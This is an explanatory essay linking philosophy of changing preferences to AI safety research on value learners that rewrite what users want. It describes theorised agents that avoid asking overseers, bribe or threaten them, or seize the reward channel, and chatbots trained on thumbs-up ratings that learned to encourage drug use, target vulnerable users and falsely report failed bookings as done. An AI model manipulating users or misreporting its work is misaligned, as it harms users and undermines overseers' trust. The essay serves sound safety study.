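Parfit shows that judging a choice by the preferences people end up with can produce a contradiction. In his example, he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would be glad of his choice either way. If being glad proved that he had chosen better, each evening would be better than the other. He suggests comparing how strongly he would feel in each case. If he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about *Lear*, he should stay at home.

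Heathwood tests this approach with what he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you would not choose, and you can never go back. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. The pill works so well that your new life will satisfy far more of your desires than your old one would have.

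Heathwood would not take the offer, but he still thinks the new life would be better for him. He points out that judging everything by present desires has its own absurd results, such as implying that people should never try an unfamiliar cuisine they would love. He also denies that refusing the better life is irrational, though he leaves open what makes the refusal rational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an online essay, discusses a similar pill for a man who is already happy. Unlike a user of Nozick's machine, the man would have accurate beliefs and real relationships afterwards. If subjective well-being were all that mattered, he should swap his attachments for more satisfying ones.

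Ordinary life includes choices of this kind. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls the experiences they lead to transformative. Randell (2023) explains in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that such an experience changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what something is like when they could not have known beforehand, as tasting durian for the first time does. It also changes something central to who they are, such as their values. Having a child can do both. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should weigh each outcome by its probability and how much they value it. But a prospective parent does not know what parenthood will be like, and may value it differently once it begins.

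Richard Pettigrew wrote a book about such choices after a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. In a 2021 Open for Debate blog post with the same title as the book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he suggests that a person is a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the group and should give some weight to the selves who will live with the results. Past selves may deserve weight too, if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is.

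Pettigrew multiplies each self's valuation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a woman now gives a child-free life 6 out of 10 and parenthood 4. If she stays child-free, she will still rate that life 6, but if she adopts, she will come to rate parenthood 9. With equal weights for her present and future selves, parenthood scores 6.5, which is higher than the child-free life's 6. If her present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores only 5.25. Parenthood comes out ahead only if her present self has less than 60% of the weight, and Pettigrew accepts that his approach does not settle exactly how much weight each self should get.

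She also has to estimate what her future self will value. Randell reports that Pettigrew would have her estimate the chances from statistics and other people's testimony, as with any other uncertainty. Pettigrew uses gambles to put numbers on what each self values. Suppose the best outcome scores 10 and the worst scores 0. If she is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the middling outcome scores 7.5. Randell objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineering without danger would be a different activity, and a teacher may take pride in staying committed to students when she could have become cynical. In such cases, Randell argues, gambles will not accurately measure how much someone values the outcome.

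Pettigrew's method is a reasonable way to think about parenthood, but it offers limited protection against someone who designs a future self's values. The weighted sum includes what a future self values but not how it came by those values. If a complacency pill produced a future self who rated the new life 10, that rating would count at the self's full weight. Pettigrew could give manufactured selves less weight, but he would first need a way to tell manufactured values from values that someone has grown into.

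The same problem affects extrapolated volition. To find out what the woman would want if she knew more, an AI might model her as a parent, since some of the relevant knowledge comes only from being one. But that model would have a parent's values as well as a parent's knowledge. The AI would then have two well-informed models of her, one as a parent and one not, with conflicting preferences, and adding more facts might not resolve the conflict.

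### Engineering a global preference

Parfit's own solution depends on your wanting to be free of the drug both before and after the injection. Suppose a second drug is added that makes you delighted to be an addict. You would still refuse both drugs beforehand, but afterwards you would strongly approve of your life as a whole. If we compare the two lives as Parfit compares the party with *King Lear*, the addict's life could well rank higher.

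Zinke describes how to do this systematically. Ann wants to be a pop star, and she also wants nobody to interfere with that wish. Changing the first wish would violate the second, so a careful manipulator would start with the second. If a third wish protected the second, the manipulator would start with the third. Where the hierarchy has no top, Zinke suggests changing all the relevant wishes at once. A wish that nobody interfere with this very wish could not be changed without violating it, but the satisfaction of Ann's other wishes could outweigh that violation.

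The extreme version of this method is what Zinke calls a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and then creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, Ann will strongly prefer that it died on a Tuesday. She will also approve of having this preference, and accurate information need not change it. Zinke finds the machine hard to accept but says that readers who don't mind it can embrace the theory.

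Arbital's rule is that extrapolation should start from the mind someone had before taking a pill. This would rule out the machine, since hardly anyone would ask to use it. The rule is harder to apply when many small influences have already shaped that earlier mind, and it cannot help people who had no earlier preferences, such as those a designer makes from scratch.

An objective-list theorist could condemn the second drug without choosing between your earlier and later preferences. Parfit lists manipulation among the things such a theorist might consider bad for people whether or not they mind it. Making you approve would not change that judgement, but an AI that acted on it might have to take away a life you love.

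## A value learner that can rewrite its user's preferences

Zinke's preference adjustment machine could arise without anyone intending to build it. An AI that acts on what it has learned about people's preferences while still learning them may succeed most easily by changing those preferences. Since 2011, researchers have worked out mathematically when a learner has an incentive to do this and which designs remove it. They have proved a good deal about how to stop an AI from steering its own learning, but much less about which changes in a person count as steering.

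### Dewey's formula

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises a reward signal, so it gains by seizing the signal. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts out unsure what it ought to value. It has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for revising how likely each one is to be right. It scores a possible action *a* as follows:

score(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

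Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent does *a* now. U(h) is how good the history is according to one candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that this candidate is the right one, given the history. The agent calculates the part in brackets for each history, multiplies it by the history's probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total.

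Because of the term P(U | h), the agent judges each future by the values it would hold in that future, not by those it holds today. An online essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains why a learner needs this feature. A drone has to bring you a sandwich, but it does not know whether you are at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery scores 1 and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges by its present values, which are split evenly between the two places, going straight to either one scores 0.5 and finding out first scores 0.4. If it judges by the values it will have after finding out, finding out first scores 0.9, so the drone has a reason to learn only in this second case.

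The same feature creates a risk when people supply the evidence about values and the agent can influence those people. The essay proposes testing a design by asking whether an AI with a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise its expected score by pressing it. If so, the design has a problem, even if the AI's only job is to pick out pictures of the number 9.

### One house, three options

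Suppose Omar owns a bare field and asks an AI to build him a house. The AI could build the house he describes. It could instead leave the field bare and press a button that makes him adore it that way. Or it could teach him honestly about architecture and then build the different house he would come to want.

| What the AI does | Score by Omar's old preferences | Score by his new preferences |
|---|---|---|
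| Builds the house he asked for | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Presses the button | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Teaches him, then builds | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the AI scores outcomes by Omar's final preferences, it presses the button. If it scores them by his initial preferences, it ranks the button last and builds the house he asked for. But it also refuses to teach him, even though the lessons are honest and he would later be glad of them.

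An AI could give weight to both columns, as Pettigrew does for a woman deciding whether to adopt. Teaching then scores highest whenever the old preferences have between 20% and 75% of the weight. With equal weights it scores 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the house and 0.55 for the button. But this result depends on the button being crude. If the AI instead put up a cheap house that the old Omar would rate at 0.5 and rewrote him to rate it at 1.0, that option would score at least as high as teaching in both columns, so no weighting would make the AI prefer to teach him.

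In Dewey's formula, which column the AI uses depends on the designer's rule for P(U | h). If the rule counts whatever Omar endorses at the end of the history as the right utility function, the formula favours pressing the button. If the rule treats a rewritten brain as no evidence of what Omar values, pressing the button gains nothing. Dewey observes that, with a well-behaved rule, an agent cannot deliberately make one utility function more likely to be right. The essay replies that this helps only if people understand and trust the whole rule, since a rule that looks reasonable step by step can still develop in surprising directions.

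### An agent that prefers not to ask

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) made clearer what a well-behaved rule requires. It describes an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a 50% chance of being right. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. Each cake counts for 1 if cakes are right, and each death counts for 1 if deaths are right.

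A badly designed agent judges every outcome by its current values, which are evenly split. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will bake one cake half the time, which it now values at 0.5, and cause three deaths half the time, which it now values at 1.5. This averages 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

Armstrong's first condition for avoiding this, the same one the drone needed, is that the agent must judge its later actions by the values it will have at that time. Under this condition, asking scores 1 if the answer is cake and 3 if it is death, for an average of 2, so the agent asks.

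Suppose the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would leave it officially undecided and able to cause three deaths, for an expected value of 1.5. So it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would instead try to manipulate someone into confirming that cakes are right. Armstrong writes that an agent could steer its own education by asking people when they are tired, phrasing the question in a leading way, bribing or threatening whoever answers, or taking over the communication channel and sending itself the answer.

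Armstrong's second condition, "conservation of expected ethics", removes this motive by applying a rule about evidence to values. The rule is that if you are certain tomorrow's forecast will convince you of rain, you should be convinced already. Likewise, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each utility function later must equal the probability it gives that function now. The agent can still learn a great deal from an answer it cannot predict, since an answer equally likely to move a probability from 50% to 0% or to 100% leaves the expected probability at 50%.

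The rule also has to hold once the agent takes any particular fact into account. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option is easy, and expects the programmers to say that the *harder* one is right. The two possible answers balance out, so the simple version of the rule is satisfied. But the agent would still avoid asking, because it would lose the chance to do the easy thing. The full condition is:

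E[ P(U is right | fact, action) ] = P(U is right | fact), for every utility function, fact and action

An agent that meets both conditions gains nothing by pressing Omar's button, because the button predictably changes which utility function the agent thinks is right. But lessons in architecture also predictably affect what Omar wants. If the agent believes the lessons would only reveal what was right for him all along, the second condition requires it to count his informed preferences now, so it might build the second house without teaching him anything. If it believes the lessons would merely change him, it has to ignore the result. The condition requires the agent to be consistent, but doesn't determine which of these beliefs is correct.

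Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful. He therefore offered a rougher design that makes an agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, the agent subtracts the score it expects under *v* and adds the score it would have expected if *u* had stayed in place. In Omar's case, switching from his old preferences to his rewritten ones would give 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.6, the same as not switching, so the agent neither seeks nor resists the change. But it would give up anything it will value after the change for a tiny gain by its present values, and it has no special reason to protect the mechanism that updates them.

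### When the user's approval is the evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) turns a version of Armstrong's rule into a theorem. In the paper's model, a person looks at the state of the world and sends the agent a reward, from which the agent learns what the person values. The agent can also tamper with the reward before it arrives.

For each state of the world, the agent predicts both the reward it will actually receive and the reward that the person's true utility function would give, as far as the agent knows. These predictions agree unless something has interfered with the reward signal. If the agent jams its sensor at the maximum reward of 1, it is certain to receive 1, but it may see only a small chance that the true reward would be 1. Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to choose only actions that keep the two predictions equal, and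 prove that it then has no incentive to tamper with the signal, so it doesn't need a list of forbidden forms of tampering.

They explain the idea using the example of a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether it contains milk, but seeing milk there should. Tampering with the reward is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

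The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the designer to give the agent starting beliefs under which the two predictions agree in normal conditions. How to do this reliably was still an open question. The model also assumes that the person's true utility function never changes, so any change in Omar counts as a fault in the signal. The AI would expect a reward of 1.0 after pressing the button, when his known preferences imply 0.1, and a reward of 0.9 after the lessons, when they imply 0.5, so the rule forbids both actions.

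### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest definitions. It studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever answer comes first. Banking is easier to succeed at and scores 10, while medicine scores 1.

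| What the child knows beforehand | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either career could be their answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

Learning is *riggable* if the agent can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with by acting differently. In the last row the child isn't really learning anything, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter, so that its observations are just evidence about those facts. In symbols, with μ for a way the world might be and R for a reward function:

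P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

The middle row shows why the definitions differ. Each answer has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot rig the average. But if the parents disagree, there is no fact about which career is right until the child asks.

Even this weaker kind of influence can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win earns the reward, so the swap is not rigging. But the program makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

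Riggable learning can lead an agent to do things that are bad by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whether the child becomes a banker or a doctor. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabeled, and that an unriggable process never does.

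In a small grid version of the example, the agent had to walk to a parent before it could ask. When both parents would have said "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them and walked straight to the banker's money. It expected 4.9 points because it had not asked and so still counted as undecided, but it scored −0.1 by the correct reward function. An agent that went directly for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

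An example with an envelope illustrates their remedy. An AI told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its target, but an AI told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own instructions. To prevent this, the designers can tell it to maximise what someone *would have written* in an hour if the designers had never switched the AI on. The AI can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what the person would have written. The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default way for the AI to behave, and the target becomes whatever the process would have learned if the AI had behaved that way.

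Preventing the AI from steering its own goal also makes it harder for the designers to fix their mistakes later. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. The designers of an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### Hibbard's question of who keeps the score

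Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, came to the problem partly through his own 2001 proposal that AIs learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he accepts that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) introduced a design that he thinks would make an AI refuse to deceive itself. The agent applies its utility function to a model of its environment, which it learns from its observations and actions. But the design doesn't protect Omar, because he is part of the environment. The AI could rewrite his brain so that he is delighted in a bare field, and its model of him and the field could still be correct.

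*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) changed the scoring so that people as they are now score people's lives in each possible future. If the people in those futures scored their own lives, the AI would have a motive to change them. Hibbard also fixes the set of people whose scores count, because otherwise the AI would have a motive to create new people who were easier to please.

He splits the job between two systems. The first only observes people as they talk with separate AI assistants of human-level ability, and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. The second system acts, and it evaluates a possible future by letting each modelled person explore a simulation of that future and score it from 0 to 1. It then combines the scores so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one.

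The AI therefore cannot improve its score by changing who judges it, and it would not press Omar's button. But the judges are less reliable than the mathematics because, as Hibbard concedes, they see a future without living it. He also concedes that he has no proof that the design avoids every unintended behaviour. His definitions require far more computation than anyone could carry out.

Today's values also go out of date. In his 2014 book, Hibbard asks whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today, and concludes that the AI must relearn human values periodically. He builds the relearning into the AI's definition because an AI that judged the update by its current utility function might cancel it. Between updates, the AI gains nothing by changing people's values. But if something it does for another reason changes them anyway, the next update adopts the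 new values.

Hibbard's article *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019) compares his design with Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. It describes how current people would value futures in which their values are changed as an interesting question. The answer could favor the lessons in architecture. If the old Omar also cares about understanding what he is choosing, and this adds 0.2 to his score for being taught, teaching scores 0.7 and is better than the house he asked for. But a man who wished he were more easily contented could give the button a higher score for the same reason.

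### Eight notions of alignment

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts these choices into one framework, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a reward according to a fixed rule. In the dynamic version, each action may also change the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one and badly under another.

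Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. After three rounds the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his approval, scored each round by his views at the time, will convert him. Judging the whole policy in advance, Bob would want the AI never to show him such material, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by all the reward functions a person could come to have.

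They compare eight ways to define success in such cases.

| Notion | Whose preferences score an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Favours turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any objection the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can hold people to preferences they would have outgrown |
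| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Cannot aim for anything better than that development, and may still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, provided the AI leaves their development as it would have been | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, with no regard for later rewards | Limits what the AI can do, and still favours influence that pays at once |
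| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it may favour moving people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have, none of which may rate the AI worse than inaction | Often permits nothing except doing nothing |

Recommender systems that count clicks optimise something close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can change only once. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI with a long enough horizon will always cause the change. Suppose Omar's house scores 0.6 a year, the bare field scores 1.0 a year once he adores it, and rewriting his preferences subtracts 5 points. The AI gains 0.4 a year from the change, so it will rewrite them if its horizon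 is 13 years or more.

Limiting the AI to short horizons prevents this, but it can encourage other tricks. For instance, an AI that looks only one step ahead recommends clickbait because it attracts attention today, even though it destroys trust later. Looking further ahead may prevent that.

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit to show that using initial preferences isn't always safer. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it and score every day of it at −10. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, however much he later objects. The AI isn't trying to change his preferences, but making him a poet changes them.

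The last notion in the table is their own proposal, and its letters stand for "unambiguous desirability". Every set of preferences the person could come to have must rate the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it cannot make better by some of these preferences without making it worse by others. This rules out the button, since the old Omar gains nothing from being rewritten and might well hate it. But it can also rule out the house. The AI could make Omar adore the bare field, and that possible Omar, whose preferences count even if the AI never creates him, would rather it built nothing.

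Carroll and colleagues doubt that the mathematics alone can identify the right notion. Bob's example can describe an AI that spreads conspiracy theories, but the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. The model may not include what distinguishes a teacher from a manipulator.

Each of their eight failures is a counterexample, a situation in which the notion favours unwanted influence or prevents useful help. These do not prove that no satisfactory notion exists, and they remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably every day without a theory of whose preferences count. But the model assumes that the AI already knows all the person's possible preferences and how each action would change them, so the difficulty of choosing between those preferences would remain even if value learning worked perfectly.

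### Which results apply to CEV

CEV starts from people as they were before the AI acted. What those people would want after more knowledge and thought may be extremely hard to calculate, but the AI can't change it by acting now, just as it can't change what somebody put in the envelope an hour ago. If the designers define the procedure completely, its target is uninfluenceable, and Armstrong's worry about agents that steer their own learning doesn't apply. Arbital's rule about pills has the same effect.

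However, the procedure has to be complete. Suppose Omar would end up wanting a house if he heard one set of arguments first, but a bare field if he heard another first. If the AI may choose the order, it can choose the result, like the child who can choose which parent to ask. The procedure needs a fixed rule for these cases, such as considering many orders and reporting any disagreement among the results, which Yudkowsky would count as spread.

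Repeating the extrapolation could also bring the problem back. Yudkowsky wants people's wishes to determine how the procedure may rewrite itself, and Hibbard gives good reasons for relearning values as people change. But if a later run starts from people whom the AI has already influenced, its target is riggable unless the designers exclude that influence. Roger Dearnaley describes a similar feedback loop for a whole society. Starting each run from people as they would have been without the AI would avoid the loop, but after a century the AI would be serving an imaginary population instead of the one that exists.

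Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a privileged reward, so they regard the decision to use it as a moral choice that their mathematics cannot settle. Derek's case is a warning for CEV as well, because an AI that follows a fixed standard can still have reason to change people. The match is inexact because their model includes only states of mind that a person could actually reach, and the character someone wishes they had may not be one of them. A better-informed Derek might also give more weight to his future misery. But if extrapolated people would sincerely want to be more easily satisfied, an AI with an uninfluenceable goal would still press the button, because the theorems protect the standard by which people judge their lives but don't determine what it will approve.

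CEV does treat honest teaching better than a rule based on initial preferences does. "Knew more" includes knowing more about architecture, so the AI would consider what Omar would want if he were informed, which is the second house. It could then build that house without teaching him anything, but the actual Omar would rate it at only 0.5 and might reasonably feel that the AI had ignored him. If a short explanation would change his mind, the distance is small by Yudkowsky's measure, and the AI could give him the explanation and let him choose.

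Starting from people's preferences as they were before the AI acted also excludes only that AI's influence. By the time anyone runs an extrapolation, recommender systems and chatbots will have spent years influencing what people want, and those changes will be part of the starting point.

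## Recommenders and chatbots that change what their users want

An AI that scores itself by how well it satisfies whatever people come to want can raise its score by changing their preferences. Commercial systems come close to this. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees next, learn from clicks and viewing time. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Experiments on these systems rarely measure preferences directly. Most measure what users believe, how they rate a conversation or whether they would come back, all of which can change without any change in what users want.

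### A recommender that moved its users

Early work on this incentive relied on simulation because nobody can directly observe a real user's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes they could look up at any moment. Tastes and items were both represented as directions on a circle, and users valued an item more the closer its direction was to their taste. Most users started near 130 degrees. At each step the recommender showed a selection, the user picked an item, and the user's taste could drift towards whatever seemed likely to be plentiful. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, so a recommender could serve them more reliably there.

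One recommender was designed to maximise engagement at the next step only, while another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole series of steps. Carroll and colleagues scored both recommenders' suggestions against three sets of tastes.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Their original tastes | Tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
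| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-sighted, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-sighted recommender pushed users towards one part of the circle. Its engagement score was 31% higher than the short-sighted one's, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the users' original tastes. Similarly, after the AI has made Omar adore his bare field, the field scores high by his new tastes and low by his original ones. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way but less strongly, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

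The version with a penalty had to do well by all three sets of tastes. It kept users' tastes much closer to where they began, but got about 30% less engagement than the long-sighted recommender. A company could not calculate this penalty directly, because it sees only clicks. So the researchers also trained a model to infer tastes from past choices, and a penalised recommender trained with that model did almost as well. However, the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

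This experiment did measure changed preferences, but the researchers had written those preferences and made users easier to serve when they held certain ones. They also acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a system that plans ahead would act on its incentive to change preferences. The result shows that a standard training method will find and exploit easier-to-serve preferences if they exist, but not whether human tastes include them. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for natural development, since people left to themselves don't watch videos at random.

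### Chatbots trained for a thumbs up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did something similar with language models. They started with a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers retrained the model on these ratings over several rounds. The training produced a different kind of bad behaviour in each of four kinds of conversation.

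- *Therapy.* Users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more of them went ahead.
- *Politics.* The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
- *Booking.* The chatbot's booking tool failed, which users could not see. It learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

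In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

The booking case comes closest to preference shaping. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It could not provide the flight, so it did better with users who no longer wanted one. Elster's fox decides for itself that the grapes are sour, but here the chatbot suggested to users that the trip might not be worth taking. The researchers did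 not check whether users stopped wanting the trip; they measured only simulated approval and, in the advice setting, simulated actions.

The users in that setting also enjoyed the harmful thing once they had tried it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. But the 2% result suggests that their argument could hold even if only a few real people reward bad advice.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update released on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more eager to please. As well as flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

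*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the influence of its other signals. Some testers felt the new model was slightly "off", but it did well in trials that compared users' reactions to the old and new versions, and the company launched it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

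All of this evidence concerns approval. The same people may have enjoyed each flattering reply but disliked their cumulative effect, or some users may have enjoyed the replies while others complained. Thumbs-up ratings can't distinguish between these possibilities, and neither would show that anyone had come to want something new.

### Who was in the right?

Controlled experiments can show whether flattery changes people's minds. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery was in 11 models available in 2025. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them 51% of the time.

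The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

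| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Their own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these two ratings. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again.

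These figures compare flattery with criticism. In the live chats, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. No group talked to a neutral chatbot or to nobody, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people feel guilty. The researchers also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who felt they were in the right may have been right. The "dependence" in the title is based on what people said, after one conversation, about what they would do.

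The experiments measured a changed belief and a changed intention. The intention to apologise is a kind of want, but it may have weakened only because the belief changed. A woman who wants to keep a friend, and becomes convinced she did nothing wrong, has less reason to apologise even if she values the friendship as much as ever. Cheng and colleagues found in the preprint that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yudkowsky's "knew more" clause deals with this omission fairly easily, because it would add the friend's view of the quarrel.

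Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened participants' belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months.

### A week of real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The lead researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns in them.

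The study counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. It separates the potential for disempowerment from signs that it happened. For example, if Claude confirms someone's theory that the police are following them, the study counts this as potential for a false belief, and as actual distortion if the person then moves house because of it.

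About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs, and severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Signs of actual harm were less common. About 0.048% of conversations, or 720 of the 1.5 million, showed someone adopting a false belief. Some of these users later ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most expressed no regret. Another 0.018%, or about 270, showed someone acting against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it, and a common complaint was "It wasn't me."

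Sharma and colleagues found nobody in this sample whose value judgements had actually been distorted, and of their results this bears most directly on preference shaping. But their method depends on people recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had thoroughly changed would see nothing to regret, and in a transcript would look like a satisfied user. The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They report ratings for conversations with distorted value judgements in that set, so their classifier must have flagged some.

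Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received higher approval ratings than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only for conversations that had distorted people's actions or value judgements, which people often said they regretted. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have noticed, but harm they haven't noticed may even raise the score.

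It is less clear whether training passes this bias on to a chatbot. Developers often train a separate model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of these scoring models to select the highest-scoring answers. These were about as disempowering as the average answer. Unlike users, who appeared to prefer disempowering replies, the scoring model did not favour them, but it did little to discourage them either.

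### Attachment to a chatbot

The same study found 4,150 conversations in which users showed signs of moderate or severe attachment, mostly to the chatbot itself rather than to a character they had invented. Users most often treated it as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some celebrated anniversaries and kept files describing their shared history so that the relationship could continue across conversations. They worried about message limits and losing the connection. Among conversations with potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common where attachment was stronger.

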